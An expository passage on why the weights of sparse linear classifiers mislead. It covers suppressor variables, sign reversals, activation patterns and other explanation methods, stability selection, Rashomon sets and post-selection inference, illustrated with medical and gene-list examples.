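Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease is related to blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a classifier does better if it compares each patient's blood pressure with the normal value for their age. If the normal value rises by 0.5 units a year and every unit above normal adds 0.1 to the log-odds of disease, the weight of blood pressure is 0.1 and the weight of age is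 −0.05 per year. The negative weight means that, of two patients with the same blood pressure, the older one is less likely to be ill, because age accounts for more of the reading. A reader might wrongly conclude from it that the disease is rarer among older people.

### Weights that vanish or change sign

The suppressor is an extreme case of a general effect. In a linear regression with two attributes, all on a standardised scale, the weight of the second attribute is

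w₂ = (r₂ − r₁ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the attributes' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Logistic regression has no such exact formula, but its weights behave similarly. With r₁ fixed at 0.5, the second attribute can get very different weights:

| Correlation of second attribute with outcome (r₂) | Correlation between attributes (r₁₂) | Weight of second attribute |
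|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.16 |

The weight matches the attribute's own relation to the outcome only in the first row. In the third row, the attribute rises with the outcome but has a negative weight. This happens whenever r₂ is positive but smaller than r₁ × r₁₂.

Analysts often check for this problem with the variance inflation factor, which for two attributes is 1/(1 − r₁₂²). A value near 1 means the attributes overlap little. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models represent phrases such as "pick up", reports a reversed sign with a factor of only 1.10, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, as in the third row. The factor cannot detect the reversal because it depends only on r₁₂, while the reversal also depends on how strongly each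 attribute is related to the outcome.

In the second row, the attribute has a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome but a weight of zero, because the first attribute is a proxy for it and already provides all of its information about the outcome. Without a penalty, this happens only if the three correlations happen to satisfy an exact equality. With an L1 penalty, it is common. For example, when λ = 0.1 and r₁₂ = 0.8, the second weight is zero whenever r₂ is between 0.22 and 0.42.

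A zero weight can even fall on an attribute that directly determines the outcome. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, discuss simulated data with seven attributes, of which only X₁, X₅ and X₆ affect the outcome directly. X₅ is the square of X₃ plus a little noise. They fitted models that give each attribute its own curve, and compared the typical prediction error:

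| Attributes in the model | Error on new cases |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
| X₁, X₅ and X₆ | 0.528 |
| X₁, X₃ and X₆ | 0.539 |

The errors varied by about 0.01 between fits, so the last two models are hard to tell apart, and small changes in the data could change which one a fitting method returns. Someone who got the last model would correctly report that it does not use X₅, but that report would be badly misleading about whether X₅ is related to the outcome.

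### Why weights do not show causes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a blood test for diabetes in patients who ate breakfast although the doctor had asked them not to. In their invented data, 15% of patients have diabetes, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0, carbohydrates are the grams eaten at breakfast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The log-odds of diabetes follow from these numbers:

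log-odds = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates − 43.7

A patient with a glucose reading of 130 has a 21% risk of diabetes after a breakfast with 60 grams of carbohydrates, but only a 0.5% risk after one with 85 grams. The bigger breakfast accounts for more of the high reading, so the reading is weaker evidence of diabetes, but the breakfast itself does not protect against the disease.

Adding 10 grams of carbohydrates to the record without changing the glucose reading lowers the log-odds by 1.6. But if the patient actually eats 10 grams more, glucose rises by 4 on average, which adds 1.6 to the log-odds and cancels the fall. The weight of −0.16 correctly describes the formula, but it can't be used to predict how breakfast affects the patient or the patient's score.

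The weight on glucose does not measure a causal effect either, although glucose is associated with diabetes. In this example diabetes raises glucose, so a drug that lowered the reading by 40 would lower the model's log-odds by 16 without curing the diabetes. A zero weight is equally weak evidence that an attribute has no effect, since changing X₅ in the simulated data would change the outcome whether or not the model contains X₅.

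Flip sets, which list changes that would reverse a classifier's decision, have the same limitation. Haufe and colleagues consider it irresponsible to treat these changes as ways to alter the real outcome. To find out whether an intervention works, someone has to try it or make causal assumptions.

### The activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues' remedy from 2014 is to report the covariance of each attribute with the classifier's score instead of the attribute's weight. This list of covariances is the activation pattern:

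aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, x₁)w₁ + Cov(xⱼ, x₂)w₂ + … + Cov(xⱼ, xₚ)wₚ

In matrix notation, it is the covariance matrix of the attributes times the weights. In the two-attribute example, x₁ has a variance of 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, x₂ has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. The pattern is therefore

a₁ = 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.905

a₂ = 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0

The suppressor gets zero because the classifier subtracts everything in x₁ that x₂ could predict, which leaves the score unrelated to x₂. More generally, if both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariances, the pattern of the best linear classifier is proportional to the difference between the class averages, so any attribute with the same average in both classes gets zero.

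The pattern also includes attributes with zero weights. If an attribute's information reaches the model through a proxy, the attribute will usually covary clearly with the score. The pattern can therefore correct the mistake of assuming that a zero weight means the model doesn't use that information.

For logistic regression, there is an exact relation to the training data if we use the model's probability p in place of the score. The quantity gⱼ, which decides whether an attribute enters an L1-penalised model, is the average of (y − p) × xⱼ. The intercept makes the errors average zero, so gⱼ equals Cov(xⱼ, y) − Cov(xⱼ, p). For an attribute in the support, gⱼ equals λ with the sign of the weight. Hence

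Cov(xⱼ, p) = Cov(xⱼ, y) − λ × sign(wⱼ)

Without a penalty, the pattern is exactly the covariance of each attribute with the outcome, which an analyst could calculate without a model. A penalty gives a suppressor a small false value of size λ, with the opposite sign to its weight.

Sparse classifiers can produce a larger false value. If a strong penalty removes x₂ from the two-attribute model, the score is based on x₁ alone, including its noise, and has a correlation of 0.53 with x₂. The activation pattern therefore highlights an attribute that is neither in the model nor related to the outcome. A suppressor's value in the pattern is zero only if the classifier has used the suppressor fully.

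This check matters for attributes such as sex. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) imagine a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A classifier that uses the marker can correct for this difference by giving sex a non-zero weight, which makes its scores depend less on sex. If its developers remove sex to make the model look fairer, the scores will be higher for one sex even though the disease is no more common in it.

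The pattern has several other limits:

- Covariance only detects straight-line relations. Martin and Haufe point out that an outcome can depend on the product of two attributes. If each attribute is +1 or −1 with equal probability, neither has any covariance with the product, but together they determine it.
- Estimating the covariances takes many cases. Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, consider the method sound in theory but hard to use in brain imaging, where studies often have few recordings and many measurements.
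- The size of a covariance depends on the attribute's unit. Dividing by the standard deviations gives correlations, which are easier to compare but become smaller when an attribute is noisy.
- Like a large weight, a large covariance is no evidence of a causal effect.

### Tests on data with known answers

With real data, nobody knows for certain which attributes are related to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues therefore generated 8-by-8-pixel images by combining a signal that differed between two classes, a distracting pattern that did not, and random noise. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left, and the distracting pattern in the upper left and upper right, so any importance given to the right half was a false positive. They fitted logistic regressions to 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, from none to strong.

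They scored each explanation method by how well its importance values separated signal pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. At the strongest signal, where the classifiers were almost always right, the activation pattern scored close to 1, while LIME and reliance stayed at about 0.6. The raw weights also highlighted the upper right corner. Reliance gave that corner more importance than the lower left, which had signal and no distraction.

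These scores partly follow from the researchers' definition of importance. They counted a pixel as important if it was related to the class, which is what the activation pattern estimates when all relations are linear. Reliance measures how much the classifier depends on a pixel, and the classifier did depend on the upper right corner to remove noise from the upper left. The test shows that people should not use reliance to locate a signal, not that reliance fails to measure what the classifier depends on.

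*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to neural networks. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear explanation around one case, for example with LIME. It then calculates the covariance of each attribute with the explanation's output, giving more influence to training cases that resemble the case being explained.

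An example with three attributes illustrates this. The first two contain separate signals plus shared noise, and the class depends on whether the signals have the same sign. The third, a suppressor, is the noise alone. In a simulation, LIME gave the third attribute substantial importance and PatternLocal gave it almost none. However, the proof that PatternLocal gives it exactly zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the attributes vary about equally and almost independently, so covariances computed there would largely reproduce the original weights, including the suppressor's.

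The main test used 64 by 64 pixel images with T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds. Smoothing the noise made neighbouring pixels correlated, which turned some background pixels into suppressors. PatternLocal located the blocks much better than the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of both blocks, or when the blocks moved and rotated. But with moving blocks and smoothed noise, simple edge detectors, which don't use the network, did as well or better. They lost this advantage on artificial brain scans, where the lesions had no clear edges.

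Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings by comparing its explanations with the known answers on separate images. This was fair to all the methods, but users with real data don't have these answers, so they may get worse results.

A possibly simpler approach is to remove the correlations before fitting, which statisticians call whitening. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried five whitening transformations with 16 explanation methods on small versions of the block images. Three of the transformations brought the average quality of the explanations almost back to its level on uncorrelated backgrounds, though the benefit varied between methods.

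On the two-attribute example, those same three transformations left the suppressor with a non-zero weight. Only partial regression gave it a weight of zero, and that method was among the least effective on the images. Partial regression replaces each attribute with the part that the other attributes cannot predict. In the example, x₁ becomes x₁ − 1.012x₂, which is already the best score, so the second attribute cannot improve it. But calculating the new first attribute still requires measuring x₂, so the classifier still depends on the suppressor despite its zero weight. Clark and colleagues add that a zero weight is not guaranteed with more than two attributes.

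*Feature salience* suggests that some explanations of image classifiers depend more on the image than on what the network has learned. The researchers trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second, half of each class had one, and in a third, none did. The first group of networks learned to use the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was equally common in both classes.

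Five explanation methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three groups of networks, even those that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3%.

When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had the high numbers, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area without the watermark. Contributions measured from zero could behave this way, because a bright pixel is far from zero in one coding and close to it in the other. The weights of a linear classifier avoid this problem because they do not depend on the test image, but contributions still have it if the reference value is arbitrary.

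### Should an explanation follow the model or the data?

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard for explanation methods, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every attribute to which it gives non-zero importance is statistically associated with the outcome. The method may still give zero importance to an associated attribute. Weights fail this standard because a suppressor can have a non-zero weight without being associated with the outcome. LIME, reliance and several other popular methods also fail it.

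The opposing view is that a report about a model should name whatever changes the model's output. Chen and colleagues call such a report "true to the model" and one that respects the correlations between attributes "true to the data". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between the two a source of controversy.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) suggests another criterion, that an attribute's importance should correspond to how much predictive power it gives the model. The suppressor is important by this criterion because it raises accuracy from 86.8% to 96.9%.

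The two main versions of Shapley values correspond to the two sides. The marginal or interventional version ignores correlations between attributes, while the conditional or observational version accounts for them. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends the marginal version for sparse models and the conditional version for models with highly correlated inputs. These recommendations conflict when a sparse model has highly correlated inputs.

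The table uses a case from the two-attribute example, with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. It shows how each version divides the score between the attributes, first for the best classifier and then for a classifier whose score is x₁.

| Classifier | Version | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂ | Marginal | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| 0.70x₁ − 0.71x₂ | Conditional | 0.82 | −0.13 |
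| x₁ | Marginal | 2.00 | 0 |
| x₁ | Conditional | 1.49 | 0.51 |

The marginal version follows the model exactly, so it credits the suppressor in the first classifier. The conditional version reduces that credit but does not remove it. In the second classifier, it credits x₂ with a quarter of the score, although x₂ is not in the model and has no relation to the outcome. An attribution method can therefore be "true to the data" in Chen and colleagues' sense and still lack the statistical association property.

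Which kind of report is better depends on its purpose. *On the interpretation of weight vectors* contrasts a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue with a paralysed patient who communicates through a brain–computer interface. The surgeon needs to know where a brain function originates, and could be dangerously misled by a region that only helps to cancel noise. The interface has to decode the patient's brain signals accurately, so its classifier should include the noise measurement.

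A biologist looking for genes to study is in the surgeon's position, but an engineer maintaining the classifier needs to know that it uses x₂. If a report gave x₂ zero importance and the engineer removed the sensor to save money, accuracy would drop by ten points even after refitting. If the sensor broke and sent random readings of the usual size, accuracy would fall to 81%.

Haufe and colleagues argue that even checks on a model require the association property. A doctor may reject a good classifier because it gives weight to something unrelated to the disease, and an auditor may wrongly infer discrimination from a weight on sex. These risks are real, but they come from treating the weights as evidence about people. The weights show exactly whether a sparse classifier's formula contains sex, and an explanation that hid a non-zero weight would make the audit worse. The auditor should also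 compare the scores of men and women.

Martin and Haufe try to preserve the association property while still considering attributes together. Their method, cc-Shapley, measures how much an attribute improves the prediction of the outcome when the other attributes are set by intervention rather than merely observed. In the breakfast example, setting a patient's glucose level by intervention breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes. Carbohydrates then carry no information about diabetes, so their importance is zero. Knowing the carbohydrates still makes the glucose reading more informative, and the method credits that gain to glucose.

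An earlier method, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), also uses interventions, but it explains the model's output, whereas cc-Shapley explains the outcome. Martin and Haufe found that the earlier method still gives carbohydrates a negative importance.

In simulated diabetes data where a high body mass index raises the risk, conditional Shapley values for the outcome gave body mass index a negative importance because blood sugar was among the other attributes. cc-Shapley gave it a positive importance. In 3,000 random linear systems with eight attributes, observing a second attribute often changed the first one's coefficient when the first attribute and the outcome both influenced the second. Setting the second attribute by intervention avoided this distortion.

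The method needs a correct diagram of which variables cause which, with no unrecorded common causes. In the 3,000 simulations, an algorithm could recover the diagram from the data because all relations were linear and the noise was not bell-shaped. With most real data, experts would have to supply the diagram. The method also requires new models for every combination of attributes, so its results describe the outcome rather than the particular classifier a hospital or bank is using.

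A report on a sparse classifier can show both which attributes the classifier uses and whether they are themselves related to the outcome by listing each attribute's weight next to its own correlation with the outcome. Attributes whose weight and correlation disagree are worth examining further.

| Weight | Correlation with outcome | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero | Same sign | Whether a common cause could explain the relation |
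| Non-zero | Opposite sign | Which other attribute reverses the sign |
| Non-zero | Close to zero | Which attribute it corrects, and how much accuracy falls without it |
| Zero | Clearly non-zero | Which attribute in the support acts as its proxy |

Small samples make the third row hard to apply. With 100 cases, an attribute unrelated to the outcome will often show a correlation of 0.1 by chance, and one with a true correlation of 0.1 will often show none. The report should give a margin of error, which is about ±0.2 for 100 cases.

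## Checking whether equally accurate models would use other attributes

The alternative mammography score from Liu and colleagues replaces oval shape with a second age threshold and keeps the other points the same. It did about as well as the original on the test patients, with an AUC of 0.859 against 0.853. Someone who has seen only the original can tell that it uses oval shape, but would be wrong to conclude that an accurate score needs oval shape.

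The AUC gap of 0.006 is too small to show which score is better. The AUC is the share of malignant–benign pairs in which the malignant lesion has the higher total, with ties counted as half. The full dataset has 961 lesions, 445 of them malignant, so a test set of one fifth contains about 89 malignant and 103 benign lesions, or roughly 9,200 pairs. The gap amounts to about 55 of these pairs. Each malignant lesion belongs to about 103 pairs, so moving one malignant lesion in the ranking could account for the whole gap.

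The AUC depends only on the order of the totals, and scores with similar AUCs can give the same patient different risks.

| Patient | Risk on original score | Risk on alternative score |
|---|---|---|
| 65, irregular shape, circumscribed margin | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 50, oval shape, neither listed margin | 22.8% | 34.6% |
| 40, irregular shape, neither listed margin | 64.8% | 57.9% |

At a threshold of 60%, the 40-year-old's lesion would count as malignant on the original score but not on the alternative.

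### How chance picks between near-duplicates

Suppose two laboratories measure the same blood marker in 200 patients. Their readings, A and B, have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and each has a true correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. In any sample, one of them will look slightly better by chance. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use squared error, standardise the outcome and both readings, and set λ to 0.3. If A has a correlation of 0.51 with the outcome in this sample and B has 0.50, the L1 penalty works as follows:

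1. By the soft-threshold formula, A on its own gets a weight of 0.51 − 0.3 = 0.21.
2. The covariance of B with the remaining errors is 0.50 − 0.99 × 0.21 = 0.292.
3. This is less than λ, so B's weight stays at zero.

If the two sample correlations were swapped, B would get the 0.21 and A would get nothing. A gap of about 0.002 between the correlations is enough to exclude one reading. With 200 patients, chance produces a gap at least that large in about four out of five samples. The list of attributes would then include one laboratory and omit the other, although both measure the marker equally well.

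### Gene lists for breast cancer

Cancer researchers met this problem in the early 2000s, when several groups looked for genes whose activity in a breast tumour predicts whether the cancer will spread. One group's list of 70 genes became a commercial test. The lists predicted well but shared few genes. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) reports that a list of 456 genes and another of 231 had only 17 in common.

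The groups had used different patients, equipment and statistical methods, any of which could explain the mismatch. Ein-Dor and colleagues therefore used only the data behind the 70-gene list, which covered 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. They repeatedly drew 77 patients, ranked the genes by their correlation with the outcome, and kept the top 70. Any two draws had at least 58 patients in common, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. When they drew patients with replacement, which better simulates recruiting new patients, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

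With the original training patients, seven other groups of 70 genes predicted as well as the top 70, including the group ranked 701 to 770. About 1,200 genes were related to the outcome. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, with a typical sampling error of about 0.1, so a different set of patients could easily change the order of the top genes. Ein-Dor and colleagues concluded that researchers should not treat the top 70 as the main candidate targets for new drugs.

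Since this method ranks each gene separately, small samples and many similar candidates were enough to cause the instability without an L1 penalty. In a follow-up, *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany calculated that breast cancer studies would typically need several thousand patients for two lists to share half their genes.

The choice of list also affects the predictions for individual patients. *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability* cites a comparison of nine gene lists on seven sets of patients. The lists were about equally accurate, but fewer than half of their predictions for individual patients agreed. *A robust prognostic signature for hormone-positive node-negative breast cancer* later presented a 17-gene list that shares no genes with the 70-gene test but performs about as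 well. Its developers concluded that the problem has many equivalent solutions.

### Refitting on half the cases

An analyst can find out how much a list depends on the particular cases by fitting the model again to parts of the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, developed this into a general method:

1. Draw half of the cases at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the sparse classifier to them with a fixed penalty.
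3. Record which attributes have non-zero weights, and the sign of each weight.
4. Repeat this about 100 times.
5. Keep the attributes that appear in at least a chosen share π of the fits, usually between 60% and 90%.

Recording the signs is an addition to their method, which uses only the selection frequencies. Analysts can also try a range of penalties and use each attribute's highest frequency.

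Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with activity measurements for 4,088 genes. They shuffled the measurements of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could carry information about vitamin production. The lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. When they also varied each gene's penalty at random from fit to fit, all six unshuffled genes ranked ahead of every shuffled one.

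The method comes with a limit on mistakes. If each fit selects q of the p attributes on average, then

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

With 1,000 attributes, 28 selected per fit and a threshold of 90%, the limit is 784/800, or about one false selection. Lecture slides from ETH Zürich show how to set the threshold from the number of false selections one can accept. If that number is five and each fit selects 30 of 1,000 attributes, the threshold can be as low as 59%.

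Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, prove a version of this limit by dividing the cases into two halves and fitting a model to each. Suppose a useless attribute enters a fit with probability q/p. The halves share no cases, so it enters both fits with probability (q/p)². Suppose the attribute appears in 90 of 100 fits, which form 50 such pairs. The ten fits without it belong to at most ten pairs, so it appears in both fits of at least 40 pairs, or 80%. In general, an attribute that appears in a fraction π of the fits appears in both fits of at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the pairs. For a useless attribute, the fraction of pairs averages (q/p)², so the probability that it reaches 2π − 1 is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Summing this bound over p attributes gives the formula.

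Meinshausen and Bühlmann's proof assumes that the fits select useful attributes at least as well as random guessing would, which is easy to accept. It also assumes that the useless attributes are interchangeable, so that each is equally likely to be selected. Real data often violate this second assumption, because a useless attribute that is correlated with a useful one is selected more often than the rest. An attribute is "useless" if its weight in the true model is zero, which includes a proxy that adds nothing beyond the other attributes but not a suppressor.

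Shah and Samworth need neither assumption, but their limit applies instead to attributes selected no more often than average, whether or not they are useful. With 1,000 attributes, 50 selected per fit and a threshold of 60%, stability selection keeps at most a quarter as many of these attributes as a single fit to half the cases would. The limit does not cover a useless attribute that is selected often because it resembles a useful one.

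They also tried the method with L1-penalised logistic regression on 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 of them cancerous, and 1,908 genes. Each fit selected eight genes, and they allowed an average of at most half a gene from the rarely selected group into the final set. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's limit was so strict that only 1.1 genes remained on average, and the resulting classifiers got about 22% of test samples wrong. A sharper limit, which assumes that the selection frequencies follow a typical pattern, kept 5.1 genes and reduced the error to about 16%, compared with a third for labelling every sample as cancer.

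The limit is not very informative when there are few attributes to choose from. For the 13 wine measurements, with five selected per fit and a threshold of 90%, it allows 2.4 false selections. The selection frequencies are still worth reporting.

Near-duplicates can mislead anyone who looks at each frequency separately. If the readings from laboratories A and B do equally well in the full sample of 200 patients, each will appear in about 60% of the half-samples. A 90% threshold would exclude both from the final list, although every fit uses at least one. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's definition also covers groups of attributes, so the analyst can count how often at least one member of a group appears.

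### All the models that fit almost as well

Resampling changes the cases and keeps the fitting method the same. One can also keep the cases and ask which other models would fit them almost as well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the Rashomon set as all models of a given kind whose expected loss satisfies

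loss ≤ loss of a reference model + ε

The reference could be the best model found or a rule already in use, such as a hospital's flowchart for judging how badly a patient is injured. Fisher and colleagues then calculate the lowest and highest reliance on each attribute across the set. If the lowest value is well above zero, every good model of that kind relies on the attribute. If the highest is close to zero, none of them relies on it much.

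The example of the two laboratories shows how wide such a range can be. The table gives four linear models for a sample in which each reading has a correlation of exactly 0.5 with the outcome. A model's reliance on a reading is the rise in its squared error when that reading's contribution is removed.

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Squared error | Reliance on A | Reliance on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
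| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.749 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.86 | −0.36 | 0.756 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

All four errors are within 1% of the lowest possible, so at that margin the data do not determine even the signs of the weights. A sparsity limit of one attribute rules out the top and bottom rows, which have the extreme weights, but the choice between A and B remains arbitrary.

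Dropping both A and B raises the error to 1, even though the range for each includes zero. The separate ranges therefore don't show whether a good model could do without both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) avoids this problem by recording each model's reliance on all attributes together, which shows that models relying less on A rely more on B.

The range also depends on the margin ε, which has no standard value. Liu and colleagues allow a loss up to 30% above the best, which is generous. A larger margin can widen the range but never narrow it, so a range reported without its margin is hard to interpret. One reasonable choice is the uncertainty in the measured loss, because the data cannot reliably rank models whose losses differ by less than that.

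Finding every model in the set can be hard. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that just ten attributes and up to four levels of questions may give more than 10¹² near-optimal trees. For linear models the number is infinite, because any weight can change by a tiny amount. Liu and Lodi get a finite set by counting supports and giving each one its best weights. They reuse their branch-and-bound search, but discard a branch only if its lower bound exceeds the best loss by more than the margin.

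They demonstrated this in 2026 on a synthetic problem with 1,000 cases and 1,000 attributes. Neighbouring attributes had a correlation of 0.9, and ten evenly spaced ones determined the probability of each class. The program collected the best 1,000 supports of up to ten attributes, with losses within 10% of the lowest. The attributes that appeared most often, and those with the highest reliance, were nearly all among the true ten. The main exception was attribute 599, which appeared in place of its neighbour 600. The two had similar importance, so the models could use either.

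The cap of 1,000 may have made the ranges too narrow. If each of the ten true attributes could be swapped for either neighbour with little loss of accuracy, these swaps alone would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, good supports. When the cap takes effect, the 1,000 models found are provably the best, but lower-ranked models could rely on other attributes.

An attribute's frequency across the Rashomon set is also not a probability. Adding another copy of an attribute to the data creates more good models and lowers the frequency of the original, although nothing about the patients has changed. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that importance values calculated over a Rashomon set can also be unstable when the data change. To address this, it combines the two approaches by finding the Rashomon set for many resampled versions of the data.

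### When an important attribute was never recorded

A Rashomon set contains only models that use the recorded attributes. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025) ask how much an attribute would matter if the missing ones were available too. Their example uses FICO's data on credit applicants. The share of an applicant's accounts that carry a balance seems important in a model with no other attribute, but the range of reliance on it reaches zero once the model includes several others. The external risk estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies, stays important however many of the other recorded attributes the model includes, although the data do not include income.

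The method starts from the best possible rule that could use both the recorded attributes and the missing one, income. Fixing income at one level turns this rule into an ordinary model of the recorded attributes, so there is one such model for each level. These models may fit the whole population less well than the best model of the recorded attributes. The analyst therefore sets an upper limit on their loss and widens the Rashomon set to include every model below it. The range of reliance on an attribute across this larger set, with allowances for sampling error and differences between income groups, then covers that attribute's importance in the full rule.

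Donnelly and colleagues applied this to sparse decision trees, the best of which were right about 71% of the time. Lowering the required accuracy to 68% widened the range for the external risk estimate to include zero. Their conclusion that other attributes could easily replace the estimate goes too far, because the calculation shows only that the data cannot rule out such a replacement. Whether income or anything else would work depends on information nobody has collected. The data also cannot show whether 68% is the right limit.

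### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail after selection

Statistical software prints a 95% confidence interval beside each weight of a logistic regression. The calculation assumes that the analyst chose the attributes before seeing the data. Suppose an analyst has 100 attributes, none of them related to the outcome, and reports only the one with the strongest apparent effect. If the attributes are independent, the probability that at least one of the 100 intervals excludes zero is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so the reported interval will almost always miss the true value of zero. Refitting a model to the attributes the lasso selected and reporting the usual intervals is a milder form of the same mistake.

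The simplest solution is to select attributes on one half of the cases and calculate the intervals on the other half. The intervals are then valid for the selected model, but each step has less data, and a different random split may produce a different list of attributes.

Selective inference uses all the cases and corrects for the selection. Suppose an attribute enters the model only if its estimated effect is more than 2 standard errors from zero. If the estimate is 2.1 standard errors, the ordinary p-value is 0.036, the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero when the true effect is zero. The corrected p-value is the same probability among only the estimates that pass the cutoff. Attributes with no true effect pass with probability 0.0455, and 79% of those that pass have estimates at least 2.1 standard errors from zero, so the corrected p-value is 0.79. For an estimate of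 4 standard errors, it is 0.001. For the lasso, the correction includes only datasets that would have led to the same list of attributes, usually with the same signs. Confidence intervals for attributes that barely entered the model can be extremely wide.

The de-sparsified lasso gives an interval for every attribute, including those with a weight of zero. It starts from the lasso weight wⱼ and adds back what the penalty removed. In a linear regression, the corrected weight is

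bⱼ = wⱼ + (average of zⱼ × error) / (average of zⱼ × xⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the part of attribute j that the other attributes cannot predict, and the error is the outcome minus the lasso's prediction. Logistic regression uses a weighted version. In large samples, if few attributes truly matter, bⱼ roughly follows a bell curve around the true weight, so an ordinary confidence interval works. For the two laboratories, B predicts most of A, so the interval for A's weight is about seven times as wide as it would be without B. The corrected weights are useful for testing attributes, but they do not form a sparse classifier because almost none of them equal zero.

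Knockoffs, which Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, control the share of mistakes in the whole list. The analyst creates an artificial copy of each attribute that has the same correlations with the other attributes but cannot add any information about the outcome. A model then receives both the originals and the copies. For each attribute, Wⱼ is the absolute weight of the original minus that of its copy. If the original is useless, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive ones are false. The method keeps attributes with Wⱼ of at least t, where t is the smallest cutoff for which

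(1 + number of attributes with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ the chosen error rate

If 20 originals and one copy pass the cutoff, the ratio is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%. Because the numerator is always at least 1, a list at a 10% error rate must contain at least ten attributes or none. This makes knockoffs a poor fit for a five-attribute risk score.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main conditions |
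|---|---|---|
| Selective inference | Intervals cover the weights in the selected model at the stated rate, among datasets that lead to the same selection | A selection rule fixed in advance and simple enough to describe mathematically |
| De-sparsified lasso | Each interval covers the weight in the model with all attributes at about the stated rate | A large sample, and few attributes that truly matter |
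| Knockoffs | The average share of useless attributes in the list stays below the chosen rate | Copies that match the attributes' joint distribution, or a linear model with at least twice as many cases as attributes |

With selective inference, the weight that the interval describes can change when the list changes. A's weight means something different in a model without B than in a model with both. None of the three methods makes a weight interpretable as a causal effect, and all of them can correctly confirm a suppressor.

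### What to print beside each weight

Most readers of a sparse classifier need to know which of its attributes another analyst might have replaced, but they don't need p-values. Three numbers beside each weight show this. The table uses invented results for a classifier limited to three attributes.

| Attribute | Weight | Selected in half-samples | Majority sign when selected | Range of weights in models within 1% of the lowest loss |
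|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.50 | 98% | + in 100% | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Marker, laboratory A | 0.80 | 60% | + in 100% | 0 to 0.81 |
| Marker, laboratory B | 0 | 59% | + in 100% | 0 to 0.80 |
| Sodium | −0.12 | 64% | − in 71% | −0.20 to 0.09 |

Age is in nearly every fit, with a similar weight each time. Laboratory A's reading is in this classifier, but B's could replace it. The table should have a note below it that every half-sample fit used at least one of the two. Sodium has a negative weight here, but the sign isn't reliable enough to support an explanation, since the weight was positive in 29% of the fits that included sodium.

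The table should include the row for laboratory B even though its weight is zero. Without it, a reader would see that A is replaceable but not which attribute can replace it. A sensible rule is to print every attribute that appears in at least, say, a quarter of the half-samples. The table also needs a note with the number of half-samples, the penalty or the maximum number of attributes, and the margin for the range.

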